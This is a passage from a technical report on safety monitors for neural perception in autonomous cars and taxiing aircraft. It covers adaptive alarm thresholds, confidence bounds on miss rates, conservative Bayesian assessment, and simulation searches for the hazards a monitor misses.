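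This result comes from a dataset in which hazards are common. About 80% of the images have more rain than the networks saw in training, and the simulated streets contain added cars and pedestrians. If an obstacle required braking in only one image in 100,000, braking would require a likelihood ratio above 33,000 under the same 3-to-1 weights, and the best system might never brake. Weights chosen for one mix of images therefore can't simply be carried over to another. A useful check is to compare a system's risk with that of a car that always brakes, which equals the share of images without an obstacle.

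The calculation also assumes that the two networks' results are independent, except that the networks compete for the processor. Suppose the object detector misses 10% of obstacles and the monitor raises no alarm in 10% of images. Both fail together in 1% of cases if their failures are independent, but this could rise to as many as 10% if the same faint shapes cause both to fail. Yuhas and Easwaran also treat successive images as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

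### Thresholds that follow changing conditions

A fixed threshold can become unsuitable when the weather, the route or the machine changes. Under the cost rule, for example, if hazards are ten times as common at night, the required likelihood ratio should be ten times lower. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) describes a similar approach for bridges, which updates an estimate of the bridge's condition and recalculates the threshold with the lowest expected future cost.

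Adjusting the threshold to conditions doesn't always help. Taylor and colleagues found that separate thresholds for each kind of weather changed the total cost by no more than 3% compared with a single threshold. But with a fixed limit on misses, the threshold had to change greatly at night. Whether a team needs adaptive thresholds therefore depends partly on whether its policy is to minimize total cost or to keep misses under a fixed limit.

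The threshold can also change on a planned schedule. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a learned safety proof still holds for a machine. The monitor's threshold starts high and falls during the episode, while the total chance of a false alarm stays within a limit. For example, if the threshold starts at ten times its final value and the limit is 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5% at the start and 1.6% by halfway. This reduces needless early stops but makes early faults harder to detect.

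### How self-adjusting thresholds can hide slow faults

Other monitors adjust the threshold to keep the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses the standard method, which raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after each alarm and lowers it by ηα after each step without one, where α is the target alarm rate and η controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each step without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when 10% of steps produce an alarm.

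As long as the scores stay within a limited range, the long-run alarm rate is therefore 10% whether or not the machine has a fault. A sudden fault that raises every score by d produces about d/η extra alarms before the threshold catches up. If scores rise steadily by c per step, the alarm rate increases by only c/η, however large the total rise. In Atarmla's simulation, a sudden fault of four standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual fault of eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

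In the earlier example, fog raises a monitor's average score by three standard deviations over 20 minutes. At ten scores a second and with the same settings, the alarm rate would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. It would return to 10% once the fog stopped thickening, even though the camera might by then be almost useless.

Atarmla also proves that no monitor that must treat any drift up to a certain speed as harmless can reliably detect faults that grow at up to twice that speed. Suppose a harmless drift lowers the score by one unit a minute while a fault raises it by two. The score then rises by one unit a minute, exactly as it would under a harmless upward drift, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

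The solution is to give the monitor information about real errors. Lin and colleagues, for example, widen the safety margin after their perception system overestimates the distance to an obstacle.

### Learning from human labels

People can also supply the missing information. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), an expert labels every input that the monitor flags and a small random share of those it accepts. The method uses these labels to estimate the rate at which the monitor accepts unfamiliar inputs, adds a margin for uncertainty, and sets the threshold to keep that rate within a limit. The paper calls these accepted inputs "false positives", but they are misses in this report's terms.

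*ASAT* (2025) updates both the score and the threshold while controlling one error rate throughout. It assumes accurate labels and unchanging conditions, and it focuses on new kinds of content rather than changes such as noise or resolution, so it would need extra work to handle fog or a dirty lens.

When hazards are rare, finding the ones the monitor missed takes many labels. If one window in 100,000 is hazardous and the monitor misses 10% of hazards, it misses one hazard in every million windows. An expert who labels a random sample of the accepted windows would have to check about a million for each missed hazard found. The method is more practical for unfamiliar inputs that appear every day.

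Searching for the monitor's weaknesses can use labels more efficiently. *EvoEye* gathers new training data where its driving monitor performs badly, then updates the monitor. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the F1 score from 29% to 36% in a scenario where another car cuts in, and from 39% to 62% at an unprotected junction, mainly by detecting more unsafe frames. Each update changes the monitor's output scores, so the old threshold no longer guarantees the same false-alarm rate and has to be recalibrated.

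## How much testing shows that a monitor rarely misses?

Only hazardous events can show how often a monitor misses. A million frames of uneventful driving can reveal false alarms but not misses. If a monitor detects every hazard in a test, the test must include at least 299 independent hazards to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%.

### The zero-miss bound

If a monitor's true miss rate is p, the chance that it detects all of n independent hazards is (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of 299 detections in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A tester who sees such a record can therefore rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the required number of hazards is:

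n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Each miss raises the number:

| Miss rate to rule out | Hazards needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

Calibrating a threshold for a 5% miss rate can take as few as 20 faulty runs, but showing that a particular monitor misses less than 5% of hazards requires testing it on 59 new hazards without a miss.

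The operating time needed depends on how often hazards occur. If a vehicle meets one every 1,000 hours, meeting 299 takes 299,000 hours, or about 34 years of non-stop driving. Teams therefore stage hazards or search for them in simulation.

A good monitor can easily fail a zero-miss test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of detecting 299 hazards in a row. A team may then be tempted to repeat the test, but a pass after repeated attempts is weaker evidence. A monitor with a 1% miss rate has a 40% chance of at least one perfect result in ten separate tests of 299 hazards, so a team that runs ten tests has to report all of them.

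When misses occur, the exact 95% binomial interval gives the range of plausible miss rates. If the true miss rate were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of misses or fewer, and if it were at the lower limit, a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. In the earlier example of 1,000 taxi runs, the monitor missed two of 20 violations, so the estimate is 10%, but the interval runs from 1.2% to 32%. The RAPT monitor missed seven of 63 anomalous runs on a real robot, which gives an interval of about 5% to 22%. The table above uses only an upper limit, so it puts the whole 5% on that side.

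### Why 3,000 frames may count as 30

These formulas assume independent events, but frames from the same hazard are nearly copies of one another. A standard correction is:

effective sample = number of observations / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of observations in each episode, and ρ is the correlation between their results, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

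Suppose a test has 30 foggy episodes with 100 hazardous frames each. If the correlation ρ between frames in the same episode is 0.9, the 3,000 frames provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the monitor flags every frame, treating the frames as independent gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the miss rate. Counting each episode as a single observation gives a limit of 9.5%.

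Repeated simulations have the same problem. A team might run ten scenarios 30 times each, changing only the random details of the traffic. If the monitor detects the hazard in all 300 runs, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1% if the runs are independent, but 26% if each scenario always gives the same result. The team can't estimate ρ from these runs because there are no misses, so the cautious choice is to count each scenario once.

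When there are some misses, the team can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes or scenarios:

1. From a test with 40 scenarios, draw 40 at random, allowing repeats. Keep all the runs of each scenario together.
2. Calculate the miss rate in this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose each of the 40 scenarios has ten runs, and the monitor misses the hazard in every run of two scenarios and in no others. The miss rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of about 3% to 8%, while resampling scenarios gives 0% to 12.5%. The second interval is still too narrow, because resampling works poorly when only two scenarios contain misses. The exact interval for two missed scenarios out of 40 is 0.6% to 17%.

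Resampling fails if there are no misses, since every resampled set has a miss rate of zero. The zero-miss bound still works if it is applied to the number of scenarios. The team must also choose a large enough unit, because if ten episodes come from one storm, the independent event may be the storm.

### When the tested hazards differ from those in service

A miss rate also depends on the mix of hazards. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of hazards in rain and 20% of those in low sun. If 95% of the hazards in a test occur in rain and 5% in low sun, the overall miss rate is 1.1%. On a route where the two kinds are equally common, the rate is 10%.

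If a test leaves out some kinds of hazard, the monitor might miss all of them. If these make up 5% of the hazards in service, a perfect result on 299 tested hazards supports an upper limit on the miss rate of about 6%, not 1%. Testing 29,956 hazards of the same kinds as the 299 without a miss would lower the limit only to about 5%.

Many teams produce hazards by adding faults, such as artificial blur or rain. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) examines when such tests predict real performance. It studies software in which a checker looks for errors in a main program's output. The checker's coverage is the share of the program's failures that it detects, or one minus its miss rate.

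They accept artificial faults for estimating how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays, because stronger radiation with the same mix of particles should cause the same faults, only more often. But the design faults that a tester inserts may be much easier or harder to detect than real ones, so coverage in service could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the test result. Artificial rain seems closer to inserted design faults, since Keser and colleagues' best monitor detected it far more reliably than real rain.

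### When the network and the monitor fail in the same fog

A machine is unprotected when its perception fails and its monitor misses the failure:

rate of unprotected failures = rate of perception failures × chance of a miss, given a perception failure

The last term must come from the perception failures that actually occur. A miss rate from a separate test can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an aircraft makes a million taxi runs, 1% of them in fog:

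| Weather | Runs | Perception failures | Monitor's miss rate | Unprotected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 990,000 | 990 | 2% | 20 |
| Fog | 10,000 | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,990 | 50% | 3,020 |

Another team tests the monitor by inserting perception failures into randomly chosen runs. Only 1% of these runs are foggy, so the team measures a miss rate of 2.6%. Multiplying this miss rate by the network's failure rate of 0.6% predicts about 155 unprotected failures. The true number is almost 20 times as high, because most of the network's failures occur in fog, where the monitor is weakest.

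The same method can also overestimate the number of unprotected failures. If the monitor missed 2% of failures in fog and 60% in clear weather, the method would predict about 3,560 unprotected failures, but the true number would be 694.

Popov and Strigini derive the general formula:

chance of an unprotected failure = average failure rate × (1 − average coverage) − covariance of failure rate and coverage

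When coverage tends to be low where failures are common, as in the fog, the covariance is negative, and subtracting it raises the result. Its sign is generally unknown, so leaving it out doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly accept an overall error rate for a perception component only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, they recommend assessing each input separately.

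Correctly measuring how often perception fails and how often the monitor misses a failure doesn't reduce the amount of natural operation needed. Suppose the target is one unprotected failure in a million runs. A team that counts unprotected failures directly needs about 3 million runs without one. If perception fails once in 1,000 runs, the monitor's miss rate must be below 0.1%, and showing this takes 2,995 perception failures without a miss. Collecting that many failures again takes about 3 million runs. The team saves time only by producing failures artificially, and then it has to show that they resemble the real ones.

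### Why a better network can make a monitor less useful

Coverage depends on both the monitor and the network. If engineers fix the failures that a monitor detects well, those that remain may be the ones it tends to miss. Popov and Strigini point out that fixing a program can make the whole system less reliable if the repair removes a fault that the checker detects and adds one that it doesn't.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They saved a driving network at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor, a conventional program that brakes when it detects an obstacle with a laser scanner. At each of four traffic levels, they ran 600 trips without the monitor. They then replayed each trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a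 crash.

| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, the extra training cut the crashes that the monitor could prevent from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre but did not reduce the others. With twice as many vehicles, the network with extra training crashed 26% less often by itself but 18% more often when paired with the monitor.

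The car with the fifth network and the monitor averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels. A team that assumed the same coverage as for the second network would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

The fall in coverage is probably not due to chance, but the evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and by a rough calculation the 18% increase could be due to chance even if all 600 trips at that traffic level had ended in a crash. The simulated car was also far worse than any real one, and the test ignored crashes that the monitor might cause. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. That possibility is enough reason not to assume, without new evidence, that a miss rate measured with one network holds for the next. They conclude that a team should assess the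 network and monitor together after every change to the network.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-miss bound does not use what the team knew before the test. Bayesian methods can, but they normally require a prior, which is a full probability distribution for the unknown miss rate. Few engineers could justify their choice of prior, and that choice strongly affects the result when the data contain few or no misses.

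Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial claim. An assessor might be 90% confident, before the test, that a monitor's miss rate is at most 0.1%. Many prior distributions fit that claim, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the test has no misses, that prior puts the 90% at a miss rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. The resulting confidence is:

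θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε the miss rate in the prior claim, p the limit to rule out and n the number of hazards without a miss. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the assessor needs:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Hazards needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The zero-miss bound requires 299 tests, so the method saves testing only if the prior claim is strong. It also can't support a claim stricter than the original target of 0.1%, however long the test runs.

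If the monitor misses one hazard in testing, the assessor also needs a lower limit for the miss rate, because under the least favourable prior a good monitor would almost never miss. With a limit of 0.001%, the number of test hazards required rises from 83 to 764. With a limit of 0.0001%, it rises to 992. The equivalent of the zero-miss bound for one miss requires 473 hazards.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor can defend the prior claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting it with evidence from similar systems and from verification, which is easier for a simple safety component than for a neural network. But a monitor's miss rate depends on the network it monitors, so experience with the same monitor on another network is weak evidence. The method at least makes the assumption explicit, so an assessor can check how the result changes with a less confident prior.

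The conservative method can also be far too optimistic if the records lack detail, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show by applying it to a vehicle's safety monitor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Restoring the earlier confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the assessor doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, but about 10 trillion if the assessor does. They note a similar result in an earlier comparison by Popov, where a conservative calculation that ignored a vehicle's operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than one that included them.

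When the records don't show whether each error was a false alarm or a miss, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split between the two and using the least favourable one. Their example concerns the total error rate over all decisions, which can hide a high miss rate. If one decision in 100,000 involves a hazard, a monitor that missed every hazard but raised no false alarms would have an error rate of 0.001%. The calculation for misses should therefore use only hazardous events, as in the table above.

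They also examine the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor doubts this at all, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as error-free decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long error-free record could mean that the monitor is reliable, or that an unreliable monitor has been working in persistently easy conditions.

### Reusing old evidence

The method can also partly count tests done in other conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that was tested in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that spring and summer are no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from autumn and winter can replace about 120 from spring and summer. If the car also has 200 scenarios from spring and summer,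 the earlier tests raise confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%, and more tests from autumn and winter would add little.

Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to software updates. In their example, 69 million miles without a death support a claim about the old version. The new version needs 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% confident that it is at least as safe as the old one, and 170 million more if the assessor is 80% confident. Terrosi and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about claiming 99% confidence when the update changes the network that a monitor checks.

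### What driverless mileage can show

The best-known calculation of this type is for whole vehicles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) examined how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. US road deaths were about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the zero-miss bound, showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before cars went on sale.

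One method needed billions of miles of driving to demonstrate a modest improvement on human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this method, and similar models from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. Exact confidence intervals avoid this problem.

Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. This is close to RAND's 275 million, but the company's safety page groups deaths with serious injuries, so its figures don't show the rate of deaths alone. They imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over that distance. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is about 85% below the human figure, if that figure is accurate. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer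 of these crashes than human drivers on the roads they use, though the comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

We can learn very little from the mileage about any monitor in the cars. A low crash rate could come from a network that rarely fails, a monitor that catches the network's failures, or other road users who avoid collisions. To estimate a miss rate, the company would have to count perception failures, including harmless ones that the monitor missed, which requires reviewing the periods without alarms.

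Suppose it had done so and found one perception failure per million miles. If the monitor had missed none of the 271 failures, that would show only that its miss rate was below 1.1%. The bound also assumes that the network and monitor stayed the same throughout. Zhao and colleagues note that developers usually update their vehicles during testing, so only the failures since the last update would count in full.

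## How can simulation find the hazards a monitor misses?

A simulator can create thousands of hazards that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage on a real road or runway. To find the ones a monitor misses, engineers search for combinations of weather, lighting, traffic and sensor faults that lead to an accident without a timely alarm. There are too many combinations to test them all, so a search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Engineers call this falsification, because it tries to disprove the claim that a system always meets its safety requirement. Falsification can find conditions in which a monitor fails, but estimating the failure rate requires a different kind of sampling.

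### A score for danger without an alarm

A simple pass or fail gives the search little guidance, since nearly all the early runs may pass. Falsification therefore uses robustness, a signed distance from violating the requirement. Robustness is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For the taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 6 metres of the centreline:

robustness = 6 − greatest distance from the centreline in metres

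A run that strays 2 metres has a robustness of 4, and one that strays 7 metres has a robustness of −1.

Minimising this number finds dangerous runs, but the monitor may detect the danger in all of them. Minimising the monitor's score finds runs without an alarm, but most of those are harmless. The search should instead test a combined requirement: the aircraft stays on the runway, or the monitor raises an alarm in time. The robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two parts:

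- safety margin = (6 − greatest distance) / 6
- alarm margin = (highest monitor score before the deadline − threshold) / threshold
- combined robustness = the larger of the two margins

The deadline is the last moment when braking would still keep the aircraft on the runway, or the end of the run if the aircraft never leaves it. The divisions put metres and monitor scores on comparable scales. The combined robustness is negative only if the aircraft leaves the runway without a timely alarm. The fallback stays disconnected during the search because a successful stop would hide the hazard.

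### One round on the taxiing aircraft

Suppose the search can vary when rain begins and how heavy it is, and the monitor's threshold is 0.50. The first three runs give these results:

| Rain begins | Severity | Greatest distance | Highest score in time | Safety margin | Alarm margin | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 90% | 9.0 m | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 s | 30% | 2.4 m | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
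| 20 s | 60% | 5.7 m | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

Guided by the combined score, the search continues from the third run. A search for danger alone would continue from the first, where the monitor works well. The search tries a run similar to the third, but with the rain beginning at 10 seconds, so that it has longer to push the aircraft off course. The aircraft strays 6.6 metres, and the monitor's score peaks at 0.47 before the deadline. The margins are −0.10 and −0.06, so the combined robustness is −0.06, and the search has found a miss. The next runs would vary both settings around this point to see how far the region of misses extends.

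A search can also find hazards that no monitor could catch in time, such as a sudden cloudburst when the aircraft is already near the edge. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that, with one robot controller, an alarm at a random moment came too late in about 73% of the failures that had been recoverable at some point. A team should therefore check whether an earlier alarm was possible before blaming the monitor.

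The same approach can find false alarms by searching for runs with a large safety margin and a high monitor score. This is worth doing even after careful calibration. In the same robot study, one type of monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5% but averaged 26.5% in the test.

### Four ways to choose the next run

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A realistic distribution of conditions and many runs | Misses in proportion to their probability |
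| Bayesian optimisation | A numerical score and a small number of settings | The worst run found and a map of predicted scores |
| Evolutionary search | A score, ways to alter and combine scenarios, and many runs | A varied set of bad scenarios |
| Adaptive stress testing | Control of the simulator at each step and a probability for each disturbance | Relatively likely sequences that end in a miss |

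Random sampling is the simplest method, but if one run in 10,000 contains a miss, a team needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the score for each untried combination of settings, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. It then picks a combination with a low predicted score or high uncertainty for the next run. In the taxiing example, which has only two settings, a few dozen runs might be enough. The method tends to work poorly with dozens of settings, because there are then too few runs to fit the model well.

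Evolutionary search keeps the worst scenarios from each generation, changes them slightly and combines them. It can handle awkward choices, such as which faults to apply and in what order, and can run a whole generation in parallel.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose a disturbance at every step, such as the sensor noise in each frame. The algorithm receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances. Suppose three independent moderate disturbances, each with a probability of 10%, together cause a miss, while one extreme disturbance with a probability of one in a million causes another. The first sequence has a probability of one in 1,000, so it receives a smaller penalty. Favoring probable failures is useful because engineers usually want to fix those first, but it requires realistic probabilities for the disturbances.

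### Combinations of image faults

*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) used an evolutionary search to find image faults that endanger a simulated car in CARLA. The search chose from 175 disturbances (15 types at various strengths), which allow about 30,000 ordered pairs and 5 million ordered triples. At a minute per simulation, trying every triple would take ten years. According to the paper's abstract, *SiMOOD* cut the time needed to find a set of hazards by a factor of at least ten in tests such as emergency braking.

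Single faults caused several hazards. The car hit a fallen tree that the object detector had missed, and in heavy smoke it hit a pedestrian. Condensation on the lens produced a false detection. The search also found pairs of faults that were harmless on their own but hid a pedestrian when combined, even at lower strength. Applying the same faults in a different order changed the image slightly and could change the outcome.

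These combinations matter because a monitor that checks each fault against a separate limit could accept two mild faults that are dangerous together. Stricter limits would make it raise false alarms whenever either fault occurred alone. But the search looked for failures of the object detector, not of a monitor. To count misses, a team would have to replay the hazards with a monitor running, or add the monitor's score to the search objective. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one detector and variations of one fixed scenario, so the search may have left many kinds of hazard unexplored.

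### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

A team can also use simulated failures to train a monitor. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) did this for the experimental Boeing taxiing system with a toolkit called VerifAI. VerifAI takes its scenarios from short programs in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. The paper's program placed the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, set the time between 6 am and 6 pm, and added rain to a third of the scenes.

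The safety requirement was that the aircraft come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. The researchers ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would mostly meet the requirement over a window of ten time steps, starting five steps later to leave time for the fallback. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the labels. They excluded the camera images from its inputs because the monitor should not depend on the sensor it is checking.

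The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But the aircraft still strayed from the centreline near the markers 1,000 feet along the runway, where long black skid marks covered the line. Changing the alarm threshold could not have fixed these misses, because the monitor's inputs contained nothing about skid marks.

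The researchers added that information and trained a second monitor. After ten time steps over skid marks, it switched to a stand-in for human control, which brought the aircraft back to the centre. They also weighted the errors in training so that the tree missed fewer dangerous situations but raised more false alarms. They describe example runs but don't report miss or false-alarm rates, so the experiment shows how to find and fix a blind spot without establishing how good the final monitor is.

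### Retraining on the monitor's mistakes

*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, reports rates for a later version of this method. This version connects each trained monitor to a simulated car's brakes, runs new scenarios, adds the monitor's mistakes to the training data and trains again. Each of three scenarios had 50 rounds of 2,000 runs. The monitor used distances, closing speeds and the steering angle to predict collisions with a parked car one second ahead.

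| Scenario | Runs with a collision, no monitor | With the final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane or different lanes, with the answer supplied | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary lane following | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% |
| Pulling out from behind the parked car | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% |

The first scenario only checks that the method works, since a collision happens exactly when the cars share a lane, and the monitor's input includes whether they do. In the second, the monitor prevented about 93% of the collisions with few needless stops. In the third, it prevented about 85%, but it also raised an alarm in at least 60% of the runs that would have ended safely anyway. All the remaining collisions followed a late or missing alarm, so braking worked whenever the alarm gave a full second of warning.

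Braking changed the simulator's later random choices, so Cluitmans could not pair individual runs and these percentages compare totals. The final test also reused scenarios used to train the first monitor, which may make the results look better than they should. The monitor received exact distances, which made its task easier than real perception.

Cluitmans attributes the many alarms in the third scenario to overfitting: the tree had learned details of its training examples that don't apply to new runs. Another possible cause is that the method can't easily learn from false alarms, because once the car brakes, a needless alarm and a successful one both end without a collision. Rerunning the scenario with the same random events but no fallback would tell the two apart.

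Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) evolve driving scenarios together with the behaviour of a learned component to find the boundary between safe combinations and hazardous ones. A monitor could then trigger the fallback as the car approaches that boundary. This could catch harmful perception errors without reacting to harmless ones, but the monitor would need to estimate perception errors during operation.

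### Why the share of failures is not a miss rate

The number of misses a search finds depends on the search algorithm as well as the monitor. If a search finds 300 misses in 1,000 simulations, a better algorithm might find 600 with the same monitor by running more simulations in the region where the monitor fails. The first result therefore doesn't mean that the monitor misses 30% of hazards, or that 30% of trips would end in an accident. A search that finds no misses may not have tested the region where the monitor fails. The confidence bounds for independent tests don't apply to any of these results.

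Nazaria (2018) also argues, in *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, that one method's measure of how much system behaviour its tests have covered doesn't indicate how likely an untested scenario is to fail, because the method doesn't choose scenarios uniformly at random. Nazaria prefers to generate a complete list of relevant scenarios and simulate them all. In one experiment, this took about 27 hours on 64 eight-core machines; running the simulations one after another would have taken more than 200 days. But a complete list is realistic only for a limited set of faults, and a probability calculated from it treats every scenario as equally likely.

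### Recovering a probability

Importance sampling lets a team test dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in service / probability of choosing them in the test

Suppose a team makes 1,000 simulated taxi runs, half of them in heavy rain, although heavy rain occurs in only 1% of real runs:

| Weather | Share in service | Test runs | Weight | Hazards | Misses | Weighted hazards | Weighted misses |
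|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 200 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Light rain | 9% | 300 | 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 500 | 0.02 | 250 | 150 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | – | 284 | 162 | 32 | 6.6 |

The monitor missed 57% of the hazards in the test, but its estimated miss rate in service is 6.6 / 32, or 21%. If it had missed just one of the four hazards in clear weather, the estimate would have been 35%, because each clear run counts 225 times as much as one in heavy rain. Testers therefore shouldn't neglect common conditions, even if few failures occur there.

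The weights are valid only if the team knows the probability of choosing each run and draws runs at random within each kind of weather. Most searches don't meet these requirements, because each choice depends on earlier results. A team can instead use a search to find the dangerous conditions, then draw a fresh random sample that includes them more often and calculate the miss rate from that sample alone.

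Subset simulation reaches rare misses in stages instead. For example:

1. Simulate 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the lowest combined robustness.
2. Make small random changes to these runs until there are again 1,000. Reject any change that raises the robustness above the worst 10% cut-off, and accept the others in a way that preserves the original probabilities.
3. Repeat, with a lower cut-off each time, until many runs have negative robustness.

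If the team passes three such cut-offs and 20% of the last set are misses, the estimated probability of a miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000 runs. This takes about 3,700 simulations. Ordinary random sampling would find, on average, less than one miss in that many runs. To get the miss rate, the team divides the probability of a miss by the probability of a hazard. If one run in 500 is hazardous, the miss rate is 10%.

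Subset simulation can overlook a separate region of misses if none of the samples kept in the early rounds lies near it. The accuracy of either method also depends on the assumed frequencies of different conditions. For example, Torfah and colleagues' program puts rain in a third of scenes, a testing choice that may not match the weather at any particular airport.

### Proving that a monitor misses no alarms

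If the model is small enough, software can replace the search with a proof. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between hidden states with known probabilities, while the monitor receives only observations. The risk of a sequence of observations is the probability that the system is now in a dangerous state, given that sequence. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives a method for building monitors that raise an alarm on every sequence whose risk exceeds a threshold.

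In their example, a car may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, but its sensor reads "icy" in both of the last two cases. From a dry stretch, the car moves onto ice with a probability of 90% or off the road with a probability of 10%. Once on ice, it has a 25% chance of staying there and a 25% chance of leaving the road. There are three explanations for the readings dry, icy, icy:

- on ice both times: 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%
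- on ice, then off the road: 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%
- off the road both times: 10%

The risk is therefore 32.5 / 55, or 59%. After only one icy reading, it is 10%. With a threshold of 25%, a correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row but not after one.

The method searches for a risky sequence on which a candidate monitor raises no alarm. If it finds one, it uses that sequence to correct the monitor and searches again. Otherwise, it has proved that the monitor misses no risky sequence up to a fixed length. Unlike falsification, the search covers every possible sequence up to that length, without listing them individually. In one benchmark, it took six seconds to prove that a monitor missed none of the risky sequences among about 10²² possibilities. Monitors checked only by testing, with up to 100,000 sampled sequences, still missed risky sequences in 6 of 38 benchmarks.

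The proof assumes that the model is correct, which is hard to establish for a camera in changing weather. It also covers only a limited number of steps. For a version of the icy-road model with just three states, checking for false alarms took less than a second for sequences of up to 10 steps but about 21 minutes for 25. At ten observations a second, 25 steps is 2.5 seconds of driving.

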